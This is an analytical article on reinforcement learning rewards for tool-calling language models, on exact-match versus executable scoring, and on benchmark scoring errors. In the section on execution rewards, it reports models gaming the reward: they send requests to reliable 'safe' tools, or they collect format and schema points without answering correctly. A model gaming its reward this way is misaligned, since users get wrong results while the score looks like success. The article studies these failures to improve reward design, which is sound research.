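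Training moves the model towards whichever call was likelier at the start, which in this example happens to be the wrong one. If the model had started with 30% for the reference call and 20% for the April search, the reference call would have ended up with 82%. Over many prompts, training without a penalty moves the conditional match rate towards the share of prompts on which the reference call was already the model's most likely call among those that run. Suppose that share is 70%, but only 60% of running calls match because the model often samples something else. Training would then raise the conditional match rate from 60% towards 70%. It would lower the rate on a set of prompts where the model tends to write calls differently from whoever wrote the references.

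When rewards are equal, the likelier call keeps gaining on the others, but more and more slowly, because the factor 1 − J shrinks as more calls run. In the example, one in six running calls still matches the reference when 99% of calls run. Sinha and colleagues describe the likelier outcome as growing exponentially relative to the others, which overstates the speed in this case. They also conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, but the collapse is complete only in the limit, which no training run reaches.

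The formula also describes the average update, while real training estimates each update from a handful of samples. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO on a table of 20 possible outputs, three of which earned a reward. When the three started with odds of 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When they started equally likely, the formula predicts that they stay equal, but one still came to dominate in every run (the first output in three runs and each of the others in one). Chance in an early batch had given one output a small lead, which training then amplified.

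Sampling also makes it hard for a rare call to regain probability. With groups of 16 rollouts, a call with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups. In the other groups it gets no reward, and it loses probability to the sampled calls that run. If the reference call is that rare at the start, a reward for running is unlikely to make it common.

### When one call fails more often than the other

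So far we have assumed that each call either always runs or always fails. But real services sometimes time out, and a search with many filters may return an error more often than a broad one. If so, a reward for running gives the broad search a higher average reward.

Suppose the reference call runs 80% of the time and a broader search runs 98% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.80 and 0.98. Under the KL formula, training shifts the odds towards the broader search by a factor of exp((0.98 − 0.80)/β). With β = 0.1, that is exp(1.8), or about 6. If the model began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the reference call, it ends with odds of about 1 to 2. If these are its only two calls, the executable rate rises from 84.5% to 92% while the exact-match rate falls from 75% to 33%.

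This differs from the rich-get-richer effect because the reference call started out clearly more likely than the safer call and was still overtaken. The size of the shift depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition under which two outputs end up equally likely. With these numbers, the safer call overtakes the reference call when β is below 0.18 ÷ log 3, or about 0.16. At β = 0.001, a single percentage point of extra reliability would multiply a call's relative probability by about 22,000 at the optimum. Real training does not reach that optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, and researchers have seen models fall back on safe tools in practice.

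The same arithmetic can also favour the reference call. If a wrong hotel ID usually causes an error and the right one does not, rewarding calls that run favours the right ID, even though the reward is computed without the reference. How often a call that runs is also correct therefore depends on how strictly the service checks its inputs.

### When every attempt runs

With rewards of 0 and 1, an attempt's advantage in GRPO depends only on s, the share of the group's attempts that run, as Mroueh shows:

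advantage of an attempt that runs = √((1 − s)/s)

advantage of an attempt that fails = −√(s/(1 − s))

If 15 of 16 attempts run, each of the 15 gets an advantage of about +0.26 and the one that failed gets about −3.87. If all 16 run, every advantage is zero (training software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero).

The reward gives the model no push towards either month, whether five of the 16 calls searched for March and eleven for April, or all 16 searched for April. If the set-up includes a KL penalty, that penalty is the only influence this prompt has on the update, and it pulls the model towards the starting model, whichever month that model preferred.

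Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward become common as training succeeds. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With groups of 16, nearly every group is mixed when half of the attempts run, but only 81% are mixed when 90% run, and 15% when 99% run. The training signal therefore fades at the stage when most of the remaining errors are ones that the reward can't detect.

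Adding a second reward does not always restore the signal. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which partly concerns tool calling, shows that GRPO loses information when developers add up several rewards before comparing attempts. If one attempt earns its only point for format and another earns its only point for correctness, their totals are equal. In a group made up of such attempts, every advantage is zero, even though only some of the attempts are correct.

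### What the three-call table leaves out

The table has a separate number for every call on every prompt, but a language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on a request for Lyon also changes what the model writes for Rome. This can make the reference call more or less likely. If the service rejects dates written as "12 March", the failures train the model to write year, month and day in figures, which gives its calls on other requests a better chance of matching. But a model may also learn to leave out the sorting order on requests where that is harmless, and then leave it out on requests where it changes the result.

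When all attempts at a prompt run, that prompt contributes no reward signal of its own, but updates from other prompts still change the probabilities of its calls because the parameters are shared. Rewarding one call can also raise the probability of part of another call on the same prompt, because the model writes calls token by token and some, such as "Lyon" and "Lyon, France", begin the same way. In a rollout with several calls, standard GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so a search for the wrong month can gain probability because a later call succeeded.

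*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shared parameters can leave a model far from the KL optimum. The experiment used bigram models, which choose each token from only the one before it, so the same few probabilities have to serve in every context. With β = 0.02 and eight random starting models, training reached an average of 99.6% valid outputs. But the average distance from the target distribution was 0.70 (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap), when another bigram model could have come within 0.36. For models this limited, the prediction that valid outputs keep their proportions fails badly even with a penalty. The constant conditional match rate should therefore be treated as a baseline rather than a guarantee, though the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models, which are much more flexible.

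### Tests on language models

The most direct tests of these predictions come from simple tasks and from mathematics, where it is easier to see which of several equally rewarded outputs a model settles on. None of these tests measured the conditional match rate of tool calls.

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random number, either 1 or 2. Like the March and April searches, both answers earned the same reward, which was 1 if the format was right. They trained the model repeatedly, with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. In most runs the model learned to earn nearly the full reward, and in all but one run it ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

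Training used a KL penalty throughout, and the optimal policy under that penalty would keep the starting odds between the answers. If those odds favored 1 strongly enough, the optimal policy would answer 1 almost every time, so the runs that ended on 1 fit both convergence to the optimum and the rich-get-richer account. A run that ends on 2 fits only the rich-get-richer account, in which early luck can make the initially less likely answer win. The prediction that the conditional match rate stays constant therefore looks optimistic at KL coefficients this small.

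Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical solutions in several formats, so that they knew what each model had seen. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right final answer. The models quickly settled on one format. One model with 150 million parameters had mixed single and double quotation marks around the comment at the top of its programs. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, even though the choice did not affect the answer. The choice between "Lyon" and "Lyon, France" does not affect the answer either if the service treats them alike.

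The formats differed in accuracy, which makes them more like the calls that fail at different rates. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and the rarer format took over within a single pass through the training questions. In models of this size, the rarer format was usually more accurate. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in the model's original training data, that format came to dominate, although it was less accurate and the starting shares were similar. The final accuracy was also lower. So neither the starting share nor the success rate determines the outcome by itself. In another model, raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some solutions in a second format at about the same accuracy, which is consistent with the penalty slowing the drift.

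Lochab and colleagues tested this mechanism by changing GRPO so that rare correct answers receive larger updates than common ones, which counteracts the factor pᵢ in the derivation above. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved an average of 73.2% of problems in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 68.4% with ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, at 33.9% compared with 34.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 74.8% to 78.3% over 64 attempts but lost two points on a single attempt. The gains suggest that ordinary GRPO suppresses correct solutions that the models can find.

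More variety would not solve the problem for tool calls. The modified method is designed to spread probability evenly over all rewarded outputs. If ten different calls run and one of them is the reference, an even spread gives a conditional match rate of 10%, which is worse than the 40% in the example.

A model's outputs can also become less varied without the model drifting. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that had learned more than one style of reasoning and trained them on mixtures of two kinds of problem. When 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the solutions used it, and the shares also matched for mixtures of 75% and 50%. The models had learned which style to use for which problem, although the totals for the 90% mixture alone would have looked like one style crowding out the other. Similarly, a model that starts calling one tool far more often may have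 come to favour that tool whatever the request, or it may have learned that most of the requests need it.

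## What happens when running without error is itself rewarded?

When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded a model for making calls that run, it came to send most requests to a few tools that reliably returned something, and its answers were wrong. Their experiment tests an execution reward more directly than the travel experiment, where the run with the 90% and 52% figures had no such reward. It doesn't test executability alone, though, because the reward also included points for the right answer. Adding an execution reward lowered accuracy by about 3 points when the reward had no schema check and raised it by 27 points when it had one.

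### A benchmark sorted by the number of calls

The researchers built DepthBench, a benchmark with 163 handmade tools and 1,710 requests. Each tool always returns the same output for the same input. Each request has a depth from 0 to 6, which is the number of tool calls the model should make. Requests deeper than 1 require the model to combine calls. For example, one asks for the weather at the destination of the user's next flight, so the model has to look up the flight first. At depth 0, no available tool can answer the request.

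Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 944 requests and tested it on another 766. No tool from the training set appears in the test set, even as a distractor, so the model can't succeed by remembering particular tools. The researchers gave each attempt up to ten points and scaled the total to a reward between 0 and 1.

| Part of the reward | What it checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A program can parse the calls | 0 or 1 |
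| Schema | Tool names, parameters and types are valid | 0 to 3 |
| Execution | Every call in the sequence runs | 0 or 1 |
| Answer | The final output equals the expected answer | 0 or 5 |

The schema score falls to zero if the model calls a tool that does not exist. Otherwise, each mismatch in the parameters or types lowers the score by a quarter of a point. Execution is scored all or nothing because later calls often need the output of earlier ones, so one failure can make the rest useless.

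A correct answer earns half the points because, when it earned a smaller share, the model collected the points for format, schema and execution without answering correctly, and training stalled. This suggests that rewards for valid calls can compete with the reward for right answers, but Kulkarni and colleagues don't report which weights they tried or how far accuracy fell.

The reward uses a stored answer but no reference calls. On the Lyon request, a valid search for April that returned the wrong hotels would earn five of the ten points.

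### The effect of adding execution

Kulkarni and colleagues then trained the model with parts of the reward missing. They also trained it with ToolRL, a 2025 method from Qian and colleagues that scores how closely the model's calls match reference calls. The table shows the percentage of test requests each model got right, rounded to one decimal place.

| Reward | Overall | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
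|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 35.5 | 76.5 | 48.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format and answer | 66.2 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.6 | 98.0 | 87.3 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and schema | 71.3 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four parts | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 93.3 | 90 | 90 |
| ToolRL | 67.5 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |

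Without the schema check, the execution reward lowered accuracy on single-call requests from 94.38% to 87.29%. The percentages imply 480 such requests in the test set, so the model got 34 more of them wrong. It got about 14 more requests right at depths 2 to 4, for a net loss of about 20 out of 766 requests.

That loss is small enough to treat with caution, since the researchers report only one score for each reward and no spread over repeated runs. Their comparison of training algorithms gives some idea of how much scores can change for other reasons. With the full reward but a different algorithm, overall accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 93.2%, and accuracy at depth 3 fell from 100% to 76%. The jump to 98.57% when all four parts are present is much too large for such differences to explain.

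### The retreat to safe tools

Kulkarni and colleagues read logs of the model's attempts at every hundredth training step to find the cause of the lower score. Without the schema check, the model had learned to send most requests to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably, so it earned the execution reward while answering incorrectly.

The way GRPO compares attempts may explain why this happened even though the answer was worth five times as much as execution. The untrained model solved none of the test requests that needed several calls, so early in training all eight attempts must have been wrong in many groups. Suppose all eight attempts in such a group are well formed but only four run. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The weight of the answer makes no difference, because no attempt earned those points and GRPO divides the remaining differences by their standard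 deviation.

Now suppose one of the eight attempts gives the right answer, four run but answer wrongly, and three fail to run. With one point each for format and execution and five for the answer, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.56, the wrong attempts that ran get −0.13, and those that failed get −0.67. Training now slightly discourages running with a wrong answer. A heavy weight on the answer therefore protects against a preference for safe tools, but only on requests that the model sometimes solves.

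Kulkarni and colleagues say the schema check prevented the retreat to safe tools because it helps the reward distinguish between calls. But a valid call to the wrong tool also gets full marks for its schema, and it earns five points under the full reward if it runs. A call to the right tool with one argument of the wrong type earns only 3.75 if it fails, so the safe tool still earns more.

A more likely explanation is that the schema score gives some failed calls more credit than others. A call with one wrong type scores higher than a call with three, so the model can learn step by step to write valid calls to difficult tools. Once it can call most tools without an error, the safe ones lose their advantage, and which tool earns more reward depends on the answer. This is an inference from the formula, but it also fits how much execution helped once the schema check was in place.

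The word "most" in the description of the retreat also needs explaining. In the test, this model got 87% of single-call requests right, so it can't have sent most of those to the wrong tool. It also couldn't have called its favourite training tools, because the test set contains none of them. Requests that need several calls make up about half of DepthBench but only 31% of the test set, so they must make up roughly two thirds of the training set. The model may have sent mainly these requests to safe tools. Kulkarni and colleagues don't give the number of calls to each tool, which would show whether it did.

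A model can also settle on one tool without any reward for execution. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, trained a research assistant with rewards only for correct format and correct answers. When they gave it more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that reads the search results. They suggest that a tool which earns some reward early on gets reinforced until the model stops using the others, much like the more likely call in the March and April example. So heavy use of one tool doesn't by itself show that an execution reward caused it.

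### Rewards for programs that run

When a model writes a program and sends it to an interpreter, that is also a tool call, and researchers have tested execution rewards for this kind of call too. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained models to solve mathematics problems using Python. A right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1. In one variant, tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they subtracted 0.5 if the response contained code that didn't run. The penalty did not improve accuracy.

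Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty may encourage overly simple code, which is less likely to crash but also less likely to solve the problem. Such code would be the programming equivalent of a safe tool. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't measure how simple the code became. The share of code that ran rose even in their standard training, which had no penalty. Code in correct responses ran more often than code in incorrect ones, so rewarding right answers already favoured code that ran.

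The size of the execution reward seems to matter. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a code reward with a weight of 0.1 raised the best accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1% with one training method and from 38.3% to 41.0% with another, but a weight of 0.5 lowered accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty for failed code makes the model experiment less.

Checking execution too loosely can also destabilize training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which a language model graded invalid tool use too leniently, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The researchers tightened the execution checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with a malformed call at a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable for the 100 steps they report. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much the tighter checks contributed.

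None of these experiments rewarded execution alone, and their reported results don't include the change in exact-match rate. They support a narrower claim than the popular explanation of the gap. Rewarding execution can push a model towards easy calls when the rest of the reward barely distinguishes its attempts, but it can improve accuracy when the rest of the reward distinguishes good calls from bad ones.

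### The comparison with ToolRL

ToolRL reached only 67.49% on DepthBench and solved no tasks at depths 5 and 6, even though it compares calls with a reference, which might be expected to avoid the problem of safe tools. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the reference calls. To find Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2, a model can filter by cuisine first or by rating first, with the same result. A reward tied to one order penalizes the other, and longer tasks usually allow more alternatives. The reward under ToolRL also swung widely during training, which Kulkarni and colleagues see as a sign that correct attempts were earning low scores.

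The paper's other results make this explanation less convincing. The reward for format, answer and schema accepts every valid order, yet it produced almost the same scores as ToolRL. Both reached 14.74% at depth 2, stayed between 17% and 25% at depths 3 and 4, and fell to zero at depths 5 and 6. Because the first reward doesn't penalize valid alternatives, such penalties can't explain its failure. Neither reward checks whether the calls run, which could explain both results.

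The ToolRL model may also have had a problem of its own. It scored 37.27% on BFCL, far below the untrained model's 64.31%. When no tool suited the request, it responded correctly only 0.81% of the time on BFCL but 92.16% of the time on DepthBench. This difference might come from how the model handled BFCL's prompts, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about reference matching in general.

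Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the two rewards on NESTFUL, the benchmark of nested calls. They report an "exact match accuracy" of 0.684 with their reward and 0.476 with ToolRL. But the 0.60 they list for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is Basu and colleagues' result-match score, not the share of tasks on which the models reproduced the whole reference sequence.

The scores of 0.684 and 0.476 are therefore probably result matches too. The distinction between matching the result and matching the reference calls still matters for newer models. In *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026), GPT-5.4 reaches the right answer on 68% of NESTFUL tasks but reproduces the full reference sequence on only 42%. Kulkarni and colleagues' model probably reached the right answer more often than the ToolRL model, but we don't know whether it also wrote the reference calls more often.

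The results come from a single model size and mostly from a benchmark the same researchers designed. The scores imply that depths 5 and 6 had only ten test requests each, so 90% means nine out of ten. The tools never time out or change their answers, and a failed attempt does no harm. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that real tools can be slow, expensive or impossible to undo. On a real service, a correct call could fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and an all-or-nothing execution reward would then penalize it.

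### Valid calls that still don't match

Making calls valid doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the reference, even without reinforcement learning. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) trained a model with 500 million parameters on 268,000 example calls. They then restricted its output with a grammar, a set of rules that determines which characters may come next. The grammar allowed only existing tool and argument names but did not restrict the argument values.

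On 400 held-out examples, the grammar reduced the rate of invented parameters from 3.8% to 0, but the exact-match rate stayed at 38.5%. The remaining errors were valid calls to the wrong tool or values written differently from the reference, such as "us" instead of "US". The grammar guaranteed valid names, which the model already got mostly right, but did not affect which valid tool or value the model chose.

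However, there was little room for improvement. If the 3.8% refers to calls, at most about 15 of the 400 could have become matches, and only if the invented parameter was their only mistake. A second result better shows which errors remain when names are correct. After training on more data, the model chose the right tool every time on examples from another dataset and invented no parameters, but its exact-match rate was 59%, so the other 41% of its answers must have differed from the reference in their arguments.

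The experiment used stored examples and scored the text of the calls without running them, so its results are about whether calls are valid under the schema. Whether such calls would also run depends on the tools. Some services would reject "us" as a country code, while others would accept it and return the same result as for "US".

### Environments in which running is easy

An execution reward is only as informative as the errors an environment returns. If a service accepts nearly any call, a model can earn the reward with calls that have little to do with the request.

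Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined scientific databases that AI models use through a collection called ToolUniverse. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or wrong information without warning. They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases, covering 15 databases. They designed the cases around suspected faults, so the proportion does not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

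Software can also report errors in ways that make them look like successes. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool error arrives inside a technically successful reply, with the `isError` field set to true. A training program that checks only whether a reply arrived would count the failed call as one that ran, even if it had failed the schema check. Checking this field can still miss failures. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) reports "success-shaped" errors, in which the text describes a failure but the field doesn't mark one. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists a related fault, the "silent no-op", in which a tool reports success without changing anything.

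The table's middle column gives behaviour that researchers have documented. The last column is inferred, since none of these sources reports training a model to see whether it would exploit that behaviour.

| Property | Documented example | Likely effect of rewarding calls that run |
|---|---|---|
| Optional arguments | To train on two other datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues used a stand-in that accepts calls without optional arguments and fills in the defaults | The model leaves out the price limit |
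| Broad queries | A database of more than 61,000 structures returns at most 1,000 results per search (Singh and colleagues) | The model requests every hotel in Lyon |
| Inexact matching | A search tool returns similar entries instead of exact matches (Singh and colleagues) | The model has no reason to get a name exactly right |
| Empty results | A tool for clinical trials reports success when it returns no outcomes (Singh and colleagues) | The model has no reason to correct the dates |
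| Errors in ordinary replies | A reply describes a failure but doesn't mark it as one (*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*) | A failed call earns the reward |
| Actions without effect | A tool reports success but changes nothing (*AgentRobustBench*) | The model repeats the call or moves on without having done the task |

Optional arguments are probably the easiest to lose. Adding one can cause an error, for instance if the model writes the price limit in the wrong format, but it can't earn extra reward for execution. If each optional argument independently has a 2% chance of causing an error, a call with five of them runs about 90% of the time. The same call without them would always run, so training would favour it, like the broader search, because it fails less often.

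A query can return an empty result because of a simple mistake in its wording. Singh and colleagues asked a model to find clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", breaches of a US law on reporting trials. The correct search term was "FDAAA 801", but the model searched for the whole phrase and got an empty result. A reward that counts empty results as success would give this search the same score as the correct one.

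Models might notice such problems themselves and try another call, but they are much better at this when the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers introduced faults into tools and observed six models in 1,920 trials. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms that happened to be right. Asking the models to check the result after every call didn't close the gap.

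Rewarding execution can have the opposite effect in a strict environment, such as the simulated booking service of Cheng and colleagues. If "No results found" counts as a failure, only recorded calls can earn the reward. The reward would then push the model towards those calls, which include the reference, even though the model's call is never compared with the reference.

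## When is a call that runs but does not match still right?

A call that runs but does not match its reference can still be right, because it may be equivalent to the reference or a valid alternative, or the reference may be faulty. The call is wrong only if the model picked the wrong tool or filled in a wrong value. A low exact-match rate can therefore reflect bad calls, narrow scoring or both.

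### Five kinds of mismatch

An equivalent call differs from the reference in form but has the same result. In a hotel search where the number of adults defaults to 1, leaving it out has the same effect as writing `adults=1`, which could be checked by running both searches. Zhong and colleagues also treat "NY" as equivalent to "New York", and "Narita International Airport" to "Tokyo Narita International Airport". Their evaluator uses GPT-4o to judge whether such names are equivalent. If GPT-4o accepts the call, the model receives the stored response to the reference call, so the test doesn't show whether the real service would recognise "NY".

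A valid alternative returns something different but still does what the user asked. In one example from *Forethought*, a user wants to find a recently submitted support ticket. The reference fetches ticket 1, while the model fetches all of the user's tickets, including that one. In another, the reference searches the folder ResearchDocs for "draft", while the model first enters the folder and then searches it. Both find the same files, but the model ends up in a different folder, which could break a later call that depends on being in the original one. Ambiguous requests also produce valid alternatives, because different readings can lead to different calls.

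Some designers of test sets remove alternatives in advance, as Zhong and colleagues did when two functions could both return a city's coordinates. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, a language model removes any extra tool that could plausibly answer the request by itself. A correct call that doesn't match the reference is then more likely to be an equivalent call than a call to another suitable tool. But real tool collections overlap, and such tests don't show how a model copes with that.

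A wrong argument value can be hard to notice. In another task in *Forethought*, the model has to correct a passenger's name on a flight reservation. The update tool also takes the passenger's date of birth, so the model must look it up and copy it unchanged. A call with the right name and the wrong date of birth could run and leave the booking incorrect.

Calling the wrong tool can also look harmless. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to return two orders. The model transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool, so no call fails, but the model hasn't returned the orders.

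Finally, the reference call may be faulty. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, found an example in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The reference query selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. In SQL, the lower number must come first, so the query always returns an empty list. A model that puts the numbers in the right order finds the cities but doesn't match the reference.

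Agarwal and colleagues found that some reference calls in CONFETTI, a dataset of conversations, used the wrong function or values that didn't fit the conversation. GPT-5 checked every entry, and a human reviewer accepted, rejected or edited its proposed corrections. The human reviewed only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged, so errors that GPT-5 missed may remain.

It is not always clear whether a reference is faulty. In a flight-booking task, the user gives city names, and the reference uses the airport codes LAX and JFK directly. The model in *Forethought* looks up the codes and logs in before booking. *Forethought* treats the omission of these steps as an error in the reference. But a model that knows the code for Los Angeles doesn't need to look it up, and the user had supplied an access token, so the login may have been unnecessary too. The longer sequence could just as well be a valid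 alternative to a sound reference.

BFCL's checker can also reject a call identical to the reference when an argument is a list of lists. Agarwal and colleagues found that the checker can't distinguish one such value from several alternatives, because BFCL also stores the acceptable values in a list.

### How often is the scoring at fault?

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three annotators review 496 attempts at tasks from four benchmarks, including *τ²-Bench* (2025), which simulates customer-service conversations. The annotators read the request, the calls, the tools' outputs and the final reply, and judged whether the model had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 attempts, or 18.5%.

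| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Attempts | Disputed verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, retail tasks | Database state and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model as judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The paper gives the direction of the errors only for *τ²-Bench*, where eight of the 11 disputed attempts were right but marked wrong, and three were wrong but marked right. One of the eight failed only because its reply did not contain 1628. The user had asked what the remaining flights would cost after two cancellations. The model correctly answered $708, but the expected total included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this example under the retail tasks although it concerns flights, so their records may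 contain mistakes.

In a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the official evaluator marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because the final state did not exactly match the expected one. In some of those 20, the model had left out a required action. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the task, or the model would have corrected the error if the evaluator had not stopped it early.

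The combined dispute rate was 22% for the two benchmarks with language-model judges and 16% for the two with fixed rules. The tasks and models differed, so this doesn't prove that judges are worse, but it gives no reason to expect that a judge will solve the problem. In LiveMCPBench, a language model writes new judging criteria for each task on every run. Over 23 runs of the same set-up, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though the tested model's attempts also varied between runs.

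The 18.5% is a share of all attempts, but the narrower question for the exact-match gap is how many of the failures were really successes. *Forethought* reports BFCL v4 scores before and after human reviewers examined the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 77.0% to 85.5%, so the reviewers overturned about 37% of its failures. That share ranged from 17% to 43% for the eight models tested without *Forethought*'s own software, and from 49% to 72% with it.

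The higher share may be genuine, because the software adds lookups and logins that a strict comparison penalizes. But the reviewers may have been more lenient towards the system under development, and *Forethought* does not claim that they were independent of it. To guard against excessive leniency, they had a rule that an unrequested action with real side effects was an error, even if the final result looked similar.

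The review in *Forethought* probably overlaps with the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. Both papers report three annotators and about 89 hours of work, but one describes 496 attempts and the other the failures of 20 set-ups, so it is unclear how long the annotators spent on each case. Because *Forethought*'s reviewers examined only failures, they could not find wrong attempts that had passed. The evidence is enough to conclude that strict scoring rejects many correct attempts on BFCL, but the exact share is uncertain.

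### The same answer by another route

If a task has a single right answer, a program can recognize valid alternatives without human reviewers. NESTFUL, the benchmark of nested calls, includes a problem about painting a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. To find the radius, the reference squares 3.4, divides by 2, divides by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564. A model that divides by π before dividing by 2 gets the same radius, but its calls don't match the reference sequence.

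Basu and colleagues call their result-match score the win rate. The table compares it with full-sequence match for three older models prompted with either one or three solved examples.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Full-sequence match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 9% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 29% | 60% |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 1 | 7% | 16% |
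| Hammer2.0-7b | 3 | 22% | 25% |

With one example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 43% of the tasks correctly. At least 34 of those 43 percentage points, or about four fifths of its right answers, came from sequences that differed from the reference. With three examples, the share was at least half. The model may have learned the benchmark's notation from the extra examples, as well as better solutions. In NESTFUL, each call's output has a name, which later calls use to refer to it. A model that uses a different name can still compute the right answer, but its later arguments won't match the reference.

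The two measures still differ in newer models. GPT-5.4's scores of 68% and 42%, mentioned earlier, imply that at least 38% of its right answers came from call sequences that did not match the reference.

A wrong sequence of calls is unlikely to produce 1.3564 by accident. An accidental match is more likely when the answer is a small whole number, an empty list or "yes", since many calls can return those.

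### Accepting more than one tool

Another remedy is to store several acceptable references for each request. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, did this for retrievers, the search programs that pick a few candidate tools from a large library before a model writes any call. They started with a test set of 7,360 requests, each with one accepted combination of tools. For a request about historical events on a given date, only one tool counted as correct, although the library contained four others that did the same job.

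Zhu and colleagues used a language model to split each request into parts, one for each reference tool. For each part, a retriever found 20 candidates, and a second language model compared them with the reference tool. A third model checked whether the tools in each new combination could work together because, for example, a login for one platform does not work on another. The resulting benchmark, ToolEQ, accepts an average of 5.3 combinations per request. About 68% of the parts had at least one equivalent tool besides the reference.

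The extra references also reduced the measured benefit of training. On the original test set, a fine-tuned retriever with four billion parameters beat its base model by 7.2 points on a standard measure of ranking quality. On ToolEQ, its lead was 3.8 points, about 47% smaller. For a smaller retriever, the lead shrank by 30%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that part of the gain came from learning which of several equivalent tools the test set happened to list. An exact-match rate that rises during reinforcement learning could be misleading in the same way.

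However, the 47% may be too high. Zhu and colleagues found the candidates with the same four-billion-parameter base model that they later compared with the fine-tuned version. ToolEQ could therefore favour the base model, because that model had already ranked every added tool highly for part of a request. Higher scores on ToolEQ are not evidence by themselves either, because the benchmark uses the best score against any accepted combination, so adding combinations cannot lower a score.

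The language models also judged equivalence by reading descriptions instead of running the tools. In a later test on 568 tasks, though, models given the substitute tools completed 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points more tasks than models given the original ones, depending on the category, so many of the substitutes must have been usable. ToolEQ does not test how a model fills in arguments, so if a retriever finds a suitable tool for historical events and the model then enters the wrong date, the retrieval still counts as correct.

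*ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups interchangeable tools into sets for a benchmark with 2,375 tools. A language model compared pairs of tools with similar descriptions, and the researchers merged linked pairs into 145 sets. Merging can put two tools in the same set without a direct comparison, because both resemble a third. Checks against actual requests, followed by human review, reduced the number of sets to 95.

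An exact-match check can then accept any tool in the right set, which is as repeatable as comparing against a single reference and needs no judge during scoring. Even so, on requests where several tools might seem suitable, the best system Dong and colleagues tested chose an accepted tool only 60% of the time. The remaining failures may include equivalent tools that the researchers missed, but the result suggests that many mismatches are real errors.

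### The right result by luck

Comparing results has the opposite risk, because a wrong call can return the right result by chance. Suppose the user wants a hotel in Lyon for less than 150 euros, and every hotel with a free room happens to be under that price. A search without the price limit then returns the same list as the reference, so it is accepted as correct. If a room opens up at a more expensive hotel the next day, the same search will include that hotel too.

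Researchers who train models to write SQL encountered this problem years ago. Comparing a query's text with the reference rejects queries that mean the same thing but are written differently, while comparing their results on one database accepts some queries that mean something else. Zhong, Yu and Klein give an example of the second error, a search for people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice". If everyone in the database is 34 or over, a query that omits the age condition returns the same names.

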